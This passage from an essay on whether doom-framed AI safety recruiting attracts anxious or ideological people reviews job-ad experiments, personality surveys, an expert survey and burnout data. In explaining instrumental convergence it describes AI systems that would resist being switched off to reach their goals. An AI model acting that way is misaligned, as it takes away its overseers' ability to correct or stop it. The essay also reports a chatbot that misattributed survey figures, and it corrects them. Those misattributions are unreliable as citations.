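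With the growth sentence, the firm received 56% more entry-level applicants whom its managers rated a good fit, or about two more per advertisement per month, and nearly twice as many graduates of Germany's leading universities. All of the increase in applications came from men. The flexibility sentence attracted both women and men, and its effect on the number of well-fitting applicants was almost as large but less certain. The data show no clear difference in applicant quality between the two sentences, so they don't establish that ambitious wording attracts better people than comfortable wording. The study also has no long-term data on how the new employees performed.

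To explain the pattern, Fuchs and colleagues surveyed 2,014 science and engineering students, who each read one version of a real advertisement. The growth sentence led students to expect faster pay rises, a worse work-life balance and more colleagues eager to get ahead. People evidently infer things that an advertisement doesn't mention. An experienced engineer already has a view of the firm and so has less to infer. In an earlier draft of their paper, the extra applicants all lived outside the firm's federal state and probably knew less about it, which fits this explanation.

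If AI safety works the same way, wording will matter most for students and people from other fields, and least for researchers who already know the organisations and the people in them. The critics' argument that overwrought advertisements lead readers to expect overwrought colleagues also becomes more plausible. But the students in this survey were reading about salaries, and only a similar survey with a doom-framed advertisement would show what engineers infer from that kind of message.

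### A hard problem and a hopeless one

The 66% figure in Delfino's experiment was discouraging only by comparison, since men who saw it still learned that two-thirds of the workers had done well. The Chattanooga challenge card was more upbeat. It gave no success rate and was addressed to people who thrive in challenging environments. Neither resembles a message that humanity will probably lose control of AI within a few years.

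Delfino's model helps to explain why the distinction matters. Part of what a person gains from the job is

θ × (a − â)

where a is their ability, â is the minimum the job requires, and θ (theta) is how much difference ability makes. The 66% figure worked, on this account, by raising people's estimate of θ. But ability can make little difference at either end of the scale, when nearly everyone succeeds or when nearly everyone fails. In an example with invented numbers, one worker in five is able and the rest are average:

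| | Overall success rate | Able workers succeed | Average workers succeed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy job | 89% | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| Hard job | 66% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Nearly hopeless job | 2% | 4% | 1.5% | 2.5 points |

An able person who wants their skill to count would choose the hard job. The nearly hopeless job is by far the most difficult, but their skill would count for even less there than in the easy one. So if a doom-framed message convinces engineers that nothing they do will change the outcome, Delfino's result gives no reason to expect it to attract the able ones, and the model suggests it would put them off.

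Defenders of doom framing can reasonably reply that the stakes differ. A gain of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of preventing human extinction is worth far more than a gain of 30 points in the chance of a good report from a family. Someone who accepts the stakes and cares about them may prefer the nearly hopeless job, and in Ashraf and colleagues' model, the people who give up good alternatives are those who care a great deal. Doom framing would then select people who respond to the size of the problem, while a message about difficulty would select people who respond to the difference they can make. A strong candidate might respond to either or both.

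A high estimate of risk needn't imply hopelessness. Christiano's coin-flip estimate was conditional on development continuing as fast as possible, and he went on to demand something that would change the odds. Ladish's "I think we might all die" conveys the stakes but not whether one more engineer would help. MATS's description of its problems as "talent-constrained" is closer to the message that seems to have worked in England, because it implies that the field is short of skilled people. A recruiter who believes the risk is high could therefore say so frankly and then explain what a good researcher can do about it, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

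### How far the results carry over

The largest gap in this evidence is the absence of threatening messages. The Behavioral Insights Team tried police recruitment messages in nine cities, with themes such as service, challenge, careers, identity and belonging. Crime would have been an obvious theme, but the team lists none about danger or an emergency. A vivid threat may affect people quite differently from a dull appeal to duty, so the weak results for the service cards don't show how doom framing would perform.

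The labour markets also have little in common. In rural Zambia, only about 4% of people were qualified to apply, and just over half of those were out of work or working unpaid. A stable government job with prospects was a rare opportunity. The engineers whom AI safety organisations most want to hire usually have several good offers, and they may learn nothing new from a line about career prospects. But they also have more to give up, which in Ashraf and colleagues' model is why the choice of message matters for the most able candidates.

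The audiences were also at different stages of considering a job. Delfino's candidates had already registered an interest, and the German applicants were presumably looking for work. The Zambian posters and the police postcards, like doom-framed videos, could reach people who had never considered the occupation, but even the best card in Chattanooga added only about four applicants per thousand people. The posters and cards also advertised a particular job, whereas most alarming videos don't, so any effect a video has on recruitment has to last until the viewer comes across a course or a vacancy.

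The researchers measured outcomes that are relevant to only some of the critics' predictions. Exam results, job offers and managers' ratings help show whether a message deters strong applicants. Concern for the community is only loosely related to commitment to a cause, and it doesn't measure whether someone is slow to change their mind. The researchers did not report whether the wording in any of the four experiments attracted more people who are anxious or more people who enjoy a crisis.

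## Whether people in AI safety are unusually anxious or ideological

Doom-framed messages have circulated for years, so if they attract anxious and ideological recruits, some of those recruits should now be working in AI safety. Several surveys have measured the personality, politics and beliefs of people in or near the field. These surveys are only indirect evidence about doom framing, because none established which message brought people in.

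### Doom as an outlet for older fears

The boldest version of the anxiety hypothesis comes from within the community, on LessWrong, an online rationality forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a member who posts as Valentine suggested that many of the people most alarmed about AI may be expressing pain that long predates their alarm.

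Under the proposed mechanism, many very smart people suffered distress in infancy, before they had words or memories for it, and the pain still affects how they see the world. AI gives them a plausible danger to attach that pain to. When they describe the danger, others with the same kind of pain agree that it is terrifying. Each of them feels heard but not comforted, so each describes the danger in darker terms the next time. On this account, doom framing selects for people who were already frightened, and their new peers then frighten them further.

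Valentine thinks the community has relied for about two decades on one strategy, "to frighten people into action", including becoming AI safety researchers. When Valentine joined in 2011, people came to rationality workshops partly out of fear of AI, but also because they hoped to build a movement of unusually capable and sane people. Valentine thinks nothing comparable has replaced that hope.

In the post, Valentine accepts that the danger from AI may be real and that the mechanism may not operate on LessWrong at all. Valentine also concedes that people confident in their view of AI have good reason to ignore the idea because it is hard to falsify. Valentine was blunter in 2022, comparing the preoccupation with doom to an addiction and telling people who felt stressed about it that they were hallucinating.

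Readers of that earlier argument disagreed about whether it described them. Some recognised themselves, and one thought of friends whose dread about the environment seemed to disguise an anxiety disorder. Others felt no dread but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Several objected that the same argument could be made against anything people care about, or that frightened people can do good work while they learn to manage their fear. The replies show that some readers were frightened and others calm, but not how common either is, since people chose whether to comment.

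Valentine proposed that if the situation in 2028 still felt much as it had in 2025, and people were still saying that disaster was imminent, the community should seriously consider emotional causes. One commenter replied that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of them. Another pointed out that a delay would reveal little about how dangerous advanced AI would be when it came. A third said that none of this matched their experience, because they worked 50 to 70 hours a week and would work about as hard if they expected advanced AI 15 years later.

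These objections seem right about the test. Frightened and calm people can both be right or wrong, so the accuracy of people's forecasts is a poor guide to why they made them. The order of events in a person's life is more informative, because the hypothesis requires the fear to come before the interest in AI. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a writer describes being alarmed by a famous list of reasons for doom in 2022, finding it intellectually convincing, and doing little about it. They became more involved in AI safety and came to prefer more moderate arguments, but the risk felt real only after an actual incident in 2026. Christiano doesn't fit the hypothesis well either, since he spent years expecting AI to develop gradually and safely before he became so alarmed, though two people can't show what is typical.

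### Two personality surveys with opposite results

Psychologists usually describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scores stay fairly stable through adult life, so they are a reasonable but imperfect way to look for anxiety that predates an interest in AI.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, measured the personality traits of about 125 researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Their company, AE Studio, found nearly all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible one. Most were under 30, and 84% were men. The respondents scored significantly higher than a general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest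 gap on neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may partly explain people's interest in AI safety. However, they reported no effect sizes, and with this many respondents an effect size of about 0.2 would be statistically significant.

Older data on effective altruists suggest the opposite. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its membership overlaps a good deal with that of AI safety. In a 2018 survey, about 1,500 members rated how anxious and how calm they were. The men were less neurotic than other men their age, by a standardised difference of about 0.39 at ages 21 to 30 and 0.37 at ages 31 to 40. If you paired a random man from the survey with another man his age, the effective altruist would be less neurotic about 61% of the time.

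| | Alignment researchers, 2024 | Effective altruists, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | About 1,500 |
| Questionnaire | Apparently a short Big Five Inventory | Two questions per trait |
| Comparison group | Apparently 3,565 Brazilians, mostly women | People of the same age and sex from an online study |
| Neuroticism | Higher; size not given | Lower among men, by nearly 0.4 |

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. According to the longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they too scored higher on neuroticism than the general-population sample. Effective altruists looked more anxious than other people in 2024, whereas the men among them had looked less anxious in 2018. Alignment researchers being more anxious than effective altruists in general would not explain this difference.

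The movement may have changed in six years. AE Studio also counted only people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause, and more committed people might be more anxious. But in the 2018 data, people who volunteered more than five hours a week scored, if anything, slightly lower on neuroticism than the full sample.

The comparison group is a likelier reason for the conflict. AE Studio took its general-population scores from the paper that validated its questionnaire, which appears to be Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*. They tested the questionnaire on Brazilians who responded to invitations on social media and emails to universities in late 2020. More than 70% were women. Women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism, and the pandemic was under way, so a sample of young men should,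 if anything, look calm by comparison, which makes AE Studio's result harder to dismiss.

Brazilians answering in Portuguese may use a rating scale differently from researchers answering in English, and the two sets of scores may not have the same range. Mastrascusa and colleagues had participants rate each statement from 1 to 5, but their table of typical scores runs from 0 to 5. AE Studio shifted its own scores to start at zero. A half-point mismatch between the two conversions would move the neuroticism gap by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, which is as large as the whole difference in the 2018 survey. It is also a little suspicious that the alignment researchers scored higher on four of the five traits, since few people would have guessed that they were more outgoing than the general public.

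AE Studio also gave its questionnaire to effective altruists working on a wide range of causes, who are a better comparison group for alignment researchers than the Brazilians. The effective altruists were more conscientious and more agreeable, but the write-up lists no difference in neuroticism. If fear of an AI catastrophe attracted unusually anxious people, we would expect alignment researchers to be more anxious than people working on poverty or animal welfare. The 2018 survey hints at the same conclusion, since neuroticism wasn't among the traits that reliably predicted whether members favoured long-term causes such as AI risk. Neither result rules out a small effect. With groups of 125 and 250, AE Studio could easily have missed a difference of 0.2.

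AE Studio's respondents may also be unrepresentative. One LessWrong reader gave up on the questionnaire because it was too long, and predicted that the respondents would be mostly junior people who put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. That is a good answer on seniority, but the company recruited on LessWrong, where Valentine thinks people reinforce each other's dread, so researchers who never read the forum had little chance to take part.

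Newcomers may also differ. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, while MATS reported a ratio of 2.6 to one among its summer 2024 applicants. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, researchers with much larger samples of effective altruists said that AE Studio had overstated the movement's preference for other causes over AI risk, another reason to doubt that its respondents were typical.

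These surveys therefore don't establish whether people in AI safety are more anxious than comparable people. The 2018 survey had a better comparison group but covered a different population.

### Anxiety and belief in doom among the public

More recent research on the American public gives the anxiety hypothesis some support. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that people who were less neurotic, less lonely and more familiar with technology tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with extreme negative views.

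A doom-framed message thus matches what more anxious people already tend to think, and may hold their attention better. The link with familiarity fits the critics' fear that such messages appeal least to technical people. But the study measured opinions about AI, and very few people who are pessimistic about AI apply for a research fellowship.

Belief in an approaching catastrophe is not merely a sign of anxiety, either. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues' survey of 1,409 US adults with varied religious affiliations. Nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures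 against it. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risk as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures.

These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The study can't show that the beliefs caused the reactions. It does suggest that many people would be sympathetic to doom framing, not only the unusually anxious, and that they would disagree about whether anyone could do something about the danger.

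### Politics, values and a pause

The critics' charge that doom framing attracts ideological people needs separate evidence. In AE Studio's survey, about 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The researchers gave a great deal of moral weight to compassion and little to tradition and authority, while their views on individual liberty varied widely. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

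Berg and colleagues reasonably worry that a field with almost no conservatives will have blind spots, especially when it tries to influence policy. But political uniformity is weak evidence that doom framing affects who enters the field. The survey didn't compare the researchers' politics with those of other young machine-learning researchers, who may lean the same way. A field's politics can also come from the universities and social circles where it recruits, regardless of its messaging.

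Support for a pause is just as ambiguous. Respondents generally thought alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before AGI arrives, which is a straightforward reason to want more time. But in AE Studio's statistical model of who supported a pause, the strongest single predictor was how much moral weight a person gave to liberty. Values evidently have some bearing on these conclusions, as they probably do on most people's views about regulation.

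The critics are more worried about people who arrive with fixed conclusions and revise them slowly. AE Studio's survey didn't measure that directly, but it asked researchers what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. The answers suggest that members of the community disagree with what they take to be its doctrine. Respondents expected the community to predict AGI within five years, though most didn't predict it themselves. They expected colleagues to see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most colleagues didn't. They also underestimated how hopeful others were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

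The same answers bear on Valentine's description of people reflecting doom back to each other. If the gloomiest members talk most, everyone may overestimate how gloomy the others are, even if no one's own view gets darker. A newcomer with that impression might still apply, or stay away, because of it. Some respondents also complained in their written comments that the community was small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers, which is close to what the critics allege.

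AE Studio's data are weak evidence against the critics' prediction about people who seek urgency for its own sake. Fewer than 15% of the alignment researchers had a strong taste for risk, and more than 70% were very patient when choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. One would expect people who seek urgency to be less patient. But a person can be careful with money and still enjoy a crisis, and neither questionnaire had questions about that.

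### Who finds the arguments convincing

Critics and defenders of doom framing also disagree about why some technical people accept the arguments for doom and others don't. Some critics say the arguments mainly persuade people who lack a grounding in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, in which case doom framing will tend to attract weaker technical candidates. Defenders reply that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments. If so, doom framing might interest strong researchers who have never heard the case made properly.

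In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study.

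In Field's survey, just over three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a much milder claim than a prediction of doom. 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. A much larger survey seems to contradict Field's. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that they were mostly not worried about an existential threat. The results may differ because thinking researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is a milder position than being worried about an existential threat.

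To measure exposure to the arguments, Field asked experts how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system told to cure a disease and one told to make money would both do better if nobody switched them off, so both would have a reason to resist shutdown. This is a central step in many arguments for doom. In the detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the term fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In the abstract, Field instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

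Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Defenders would expect this, but the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

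A handful of people could account for much of even this correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI. The safety researchers, ten or so at most, averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for the academics, and they naturally knew the terms better. Worry may also lead people to read about AI and learn the terms. Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely recognised the name for the argument.

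There is also some support for the critics' explanation, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. But the survey's questions covered logistic regression, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, which belong to general machine learning theory and reveal little about how well someone understands modern neural networks. An excellent language model engineer might never have needed a Markov random field. Some of the most accomplished people in deep learning, including Hinton and Bengio, are also among the most worried. In a separate survey of thousands of conference authors that Field cites, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

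Career choices could produce both patterns even if neither explanation were right. A machine-learning researcher who becomes worried may move into AI safety, while colleagues who aren't worried stay where they are. After some years, safety researchers will look alarmed and other machine-learning researchers will look calm, even though what they knew didn't change anyone's mind.

In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read: a summary of concerns about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. None had a clear effect on the experts' beliefs. One respondent dismissed the passage they read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The experts found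 Russell's passage the most convincing.

This experiment comes closer to testing doom framing than the personality surveys do, because participants were randomly assigned a passage to read. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so only a large difference between passages could have been detected. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone became more interested in working on AI safety. A message could persuade someone that there was interesting work to do without changing their estimate of the risk.

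### Why the average tells us little about messages

Even a better survey of anxiety in the field would have trouble detecting the influence of doom framing, because many people enter by other routes. Suppose 30% of the field came in through doom-framed messages and were, on average, half a standard deviation more neurotic than their peers, while everyone else was typical. The field as a whole would then average only 0.15 standard deviations above its peers, a difference too small for a survey the size of AE Studio's to detect reliably.

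The personality surveys also predate much of the messaging in question. They date from 2018 and early 2024, before *AI 2027*, Coxon's resignation and the recent wave of alarming videos, so they don't include people who entered because of those messages.

Even if people in AI safety were clearly more anxious than others, recruitment might not be the reason. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* describes people reporting trouble switching off from work, among other problems, and the work itself may cause these problems. Programmes could ask applicants what first interested them, then compare the anxiety of those who name an alarming message with that of those who name a technical problem. Applicants' memories would be imperfect, though, and anxious people may notice and remember alarming messages more.

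## Whether burnout comes from the people or from the work

Stressful work burns out calm people as well as anxious ones, so burnout in AI safety does not by itself support the critics. Anxious recruits would presumably burn out more often, but we can't attribute burnout to recruitment without knowing how people felt before they started, and the available surveys were conducted only afterwards.

### What people in the field report

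The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking, a website offering psychological tools, discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on an 80,000 Hours podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people didn't finish. Respondents worked on existential risks, including AI, on animal welfare, or on building the effective altruism community. Most were about 25 to 45 years old and had spent less than ten years in their field.

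Greenberg's team gave them a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
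| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg said very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Most were struggling but still able to work.

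These percentages are rough. A figure of 60% could easily be off by 10 percentage points even in a random sample of this size. The respondents were volunteers, and people who find their work distressing have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. People who had already burned out and left probably had less chance to take part. The list also seems to have prompted answers. About 30% ticked loneliness and a similar share ticked relationship difficulties, but only about 13% raised either problem when describing their challenges in their own words. Similarly, 22% ticked fear of death, but only 9% raised it in their own words.

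Greenberg gave no separate results for AI safety, so people working on animal welfare may account for much of the guilt or burnout. There is little other evidence. *Knowing too much alone* discusses distress among people in AI safety and governance, but it reports finding no study of it and reasons "mostly by analogy".

### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
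|---|---|
| Anxious people were recruited | Applicants are already more anxious than their peers, including those whom programmes reject |
| High stakes make rest feel unjustified | Strain begins once people are convinced of the stakes, and is worst for those who think their own work matters most |
| People lose hope of success | Strain grows as people lose faith in their plans, and a holiday doesn't help |
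| Jobs are short and insecure | Strain peaks when funding runs out and falls when people get a permanent job |
| Friends are mostly colleagues | People with friends outside the field cope better in the same job |
| Ambitious young people strain themselves in any field | Equally competitive work that has nothing to do with catastrophe produces similar rates |

Only the first explanation supports the critics' claim about anxious recruits. The last may also involve selection, but for ambition rather than anxiety. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty will select ambitious people whatever its advertisement says.

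Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that he has been a worrier all his life and used to have trouble enjoying weekends. He expects work on such large, fast-changing problems to cause this kind of distress in people with his temperament, and probably in many others too. If he is right, anxious recruits would suffer most, and hiring only calm people would reduce the problem but not end it.

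### Distress that came before the job

Surveys of other researchers show that people can bring a lot of distress with them to their work. In *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems*, just under two-thirds of doctoral researchers reported having had mental health problems at some point in their lives, and some of those problems must have begun before the doctorate. But the study also found more depression and anxiety among people who had been studying longer and who worked longer hours, as one would expect if the doctorate made things worse.

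In AI safety, the work sometimes seems to relieve distress. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, because doing something about it was more bearable than dreading it. A couple complained that the questionnaire had no option to say the work had improved their mental health. One had suffered badly from hopelessness before starting the work.

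These people fit the critics' description in one respect, since they were distressed before they were hired. If there are many of them, a survey of current workers will understate how anxious the recruits were. However, someone who enters the field when they are most alarmed will probably feel calmer a year later whatever they do, so the work may not be what caused the recovery. Neuroticism questionnaires are also meant to measure how anxious a person is in general, which is different from being frightened by a particular belief.

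Rodriguez, by contrast, described feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she seemed to have learned something important that few people took seriously. Therapists who treat people working on these risks told her this was fairly common. They said some clients later enter a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. After more time in the field, more of them alternate between working flat out and collapsing, while others come to feel powerless.

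This order of events suggests that the work, or the beliefs that come with it, causes much of the distress. But Rodriguez spoke to only a couple of therapists, who mostly see people in difficulty and so would rarely meet those who entered excited and stayed well.

### High stakes and the guilt of resting

Most jobs let people feel they have done enough for one day. One of Greenberg's respondents said theirs didn't because the need is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". If an extra hour of work might help prevent a catastrophe, an evening of board games seems to need a justification. That would explain both the guilt and the difficulty of switching off.

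Doom framing could cause this kind of strain even if it didn't attract anxious people. It might persuade a calm engineer that everyone's life is at stake, and the engineer might then stop taking weekends off. Changing the advertisement wouldn't prevent this if recruits soon heard the same message from their colleagues. People who work on animal suffering can also feel the same guilt without expecting the world to end.

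When people in the field discussed Greenberg's survey online in August 2026, one argued that the same belief, that the stakes are very high and too few people are working on the problem, causes both the motivation and the strain. On this view, it makes people change careers and work hard, and it also makes them anxious. If that is right, a programme that plays down the stakes to protect people's health may also lose some of their effort.

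The strain may reduce the field's output only modestly by comparison. The writer who started the discussion asked an AI model to estimate how much output the field was losing to poor mental health, and the estimate was 6–7%, with a likely range of about 3% to 13%. The writer only skimmed the model's reasoning and suspected the true figure was higher. Even a 13% loss would be worth accepting if the belief was what brought people into the field, though that comparison leaves out the suffering itself and the people who quit.

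But more motivation doesn't have to mean more strain. Greenberg compared the work to training for the Olympics, where an athlete who cares only about winning still has to rest. When he asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. She still believed the stakes were high, but no longer thought so much fear helped her.

Rodriguez also noticed that some of her guilt had little to do with the stakes. She wanted her manager to think she worked hard, and she liked thinking she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Greenberg suspects that people in such communities can end up competing over who works hardest even if nobody wants that, as can also happen at a law firm.

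### Whether hopelessness is the usual cause

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork. Its author knows many people who took weeks or months off and had the same problem when they returned. It says people become miserable because they are working on something they don't expect to succeed and think they will die if it fails.

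The post suggests two ways to check whether hopelessness is a cause or a symptom of depression. Someone who feels hopeless about most things, not only AI safety, is probably depressed for another reason. The same is probably true of someone who felt fine for years while thinking the odds were poor, and only later became depressed. Both checks are sensible, and the second would be useful in research because it depends on the order of events.

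Greenberg's figures are evidence against hopelessness being the usual cause of burnout. Burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness or depression (59% against 29%), so at least half of those who had experienced burnout didn't report feeling hopeless. Some may have recovered by the time of the survey, or not ticked the option because it also mentioned depression. Even so, many people in these fields seem to burn out while still thinking their work might succeed.

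People who lose hope may be affected more by the mood around them than by the messaging that recruited them. The post advises readers to spend more time with hopeful people because hopelessness spreads, and a commenter added that doom narratives can cause despondency. If this is right, doom framing could harm people already in the field even if it had no effect on who joined.

### The comparison with academia

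The survey's most common complaints would be familiar in any demanding profession, while fear of death, the complaint most closely tied to extinction, ranked last. That is partly because the survey included people who work on other problems, such as factory farming, and have no professional reason to fear human extinction. But the ranking still raises the possibility that AI safety work is stressful mainly for the same reasons as other demanding jobs.

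In the August discussion, one participant made this case by asking a chatbot for figures on PhD students and postdocs, who are also young, ambitious and unsure about their careers. The participant thought people in AI safety should distrust the idea that they suffer because their work is so important, since that idea flatters them.

| | Greenberg's survey | Chatbot's figures for academics |
|---|---|---|
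| Switching off | 68% have difficulty | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% have them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% in one source, 17% in another |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% in one source, 24% in another |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51% |

The academic figures are mostly real, but the chatbot got some of their sources wrong. It attributed the 39% and 26.5% to a survey of more than 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*. They come from *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy* (Lo, Park and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 117 postdocs in Massachusetts. Participants answered two questions about anxiety and two about depression, and a score of three or more out of six on either pair counted as symptoms of a disorder.

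The 51% does come from the large survey. It is the share of postdocs who, Nature reported, had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. But the respondents chose to take part, and they answered in June and July 2020, when universities were freezing recruitment because of the pandemic. The loneliness figure has a similar problem, since *When crisis hits crisis* describes a survey of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin during the pandemic.

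The 17% and 24% figures are better supported. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) combined nine studies of anxiety among PhD students and 16 of depression. The chatbot gave the size of the anxiety sample, about 15,600 students, for both, although the depression studies covered about 23,500. Across the individual studies, between 4% and 49% of students had significant symptoms of anxiety, and between 10% and 47% had symptoms of depression. With ranges that wide, almost any survey of AI safety workers would produce results similar to those for some group of academics.

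Most rows of the comparison also pair measures of different things. Someone can list work–life balance as a concern and still stop thinking about work after hours. Someone can also tick "anxiety or worry" without having had frequent symptoms over the past two weeks. For impostor feelings, *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students* cites closer figures of 51% among PhD students at Ghent University and 56% among 130 Romanian psychology graduate students, so the gap with Greenberg's 60% may be small.

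The more recent *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) combined 148 studies covering nearly 140,000 people. According to Optics and Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia?*, about 30% had elevated symptoms of depression and about 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety. The anxiety rate was three to five times that of people the same age in the general population. The researchers named short contracts, competition, isolation and impostor feelings among the possible causes, none of which requires a belief in doom.

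On clinical measures, Greenberg's respondents may be doing better than academics. He reported that very few of them had a likely disorder, whereas about three in ten early-career researchers exceed the thresholds on screening questionnaires. But Satinsky and colleagues note that those questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. Greenberg also didn't give a number or say what threshold he used, and people with severe problems may have left the field. Still, his survey doesn't support the idea that people who work on catastrophic risks have unusually high rates of mental illness.

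### Short posts and scarce jobs

Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the similar rates. Academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed, the participant argued, something else must be adding to their distress, and the stress of thinking about catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

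The argument depends on AI safety having better working conditions, which is doubtful for newcomers. The participant who made the comparison replied with a good deal of evidence that newcomers face insecurity too. The roughly 2,000 research fellowships expected in 2026 are a large part of such a small field, and many are part-time or last only a few months.

Fellows often move from one short position to another. Among 647 alumni of nine fairly advanced fellowships, about 21% had done at least one other fellowship of this kind, and 11% did one afterwards. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, for which they had to win an outside grant in 2024. Postdocs are also insecure, but their contracts usually last a year or more.

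MATS followed up 18 fellows five months after their extension ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS partly blamed a shortage of positions. The group is too small to represent the field and predates much of the field's recent growth. But the result shows why a high share of alumni still working in AI safety needn't mean that they have secure jobs.

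Job insecurity can cause distress before a person joins the field. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist describes a recent graduate (details changed for anonymity) who was so intimidated by the talent in the field that he could hardly bring himself to apply. When he did, every organisation turned him down. He took a job elsewhere to pay his bills, and it made him sad. The shortage of jobs was a large part of the reason for his unhappiness, but someone measuring his mood at the time might have concluded that AI safety attracts unhappy applicants.

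This problem, at least, seems to occur in ordinary fields too, although the psychotherapist thinks such problems arise because AI safety is not an ordinary field. About a quarter of academics in the Netherlands report moderate to severe symptoms of depression, and Voxweb's *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety* (2026) reports that researchers linked this partly to temporary contracts.

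Job insecurity can't explain all of the burnout, because senior people with permanent posts also describe guilt and trouble resting. If fellows on three-month stipends are much more distressed than permanent staff who think the risk from AI is just as high, longer grants would probably do more good than calmer advertisements. Greenberg's published results don't separate people by type of contract.

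### Friends who are also colleagues

When Greenberg visits the San Francisco Bay Area from New York, he is sometimes shocked that people can't get through a conversation without mentioning AI, even at social events. Many of his respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. A person whose friends all work on AI risk has few chances to stop thinking about it, and an argument about whether it is right to work at an AI company can end a friendship as well as make the office unpleasant.

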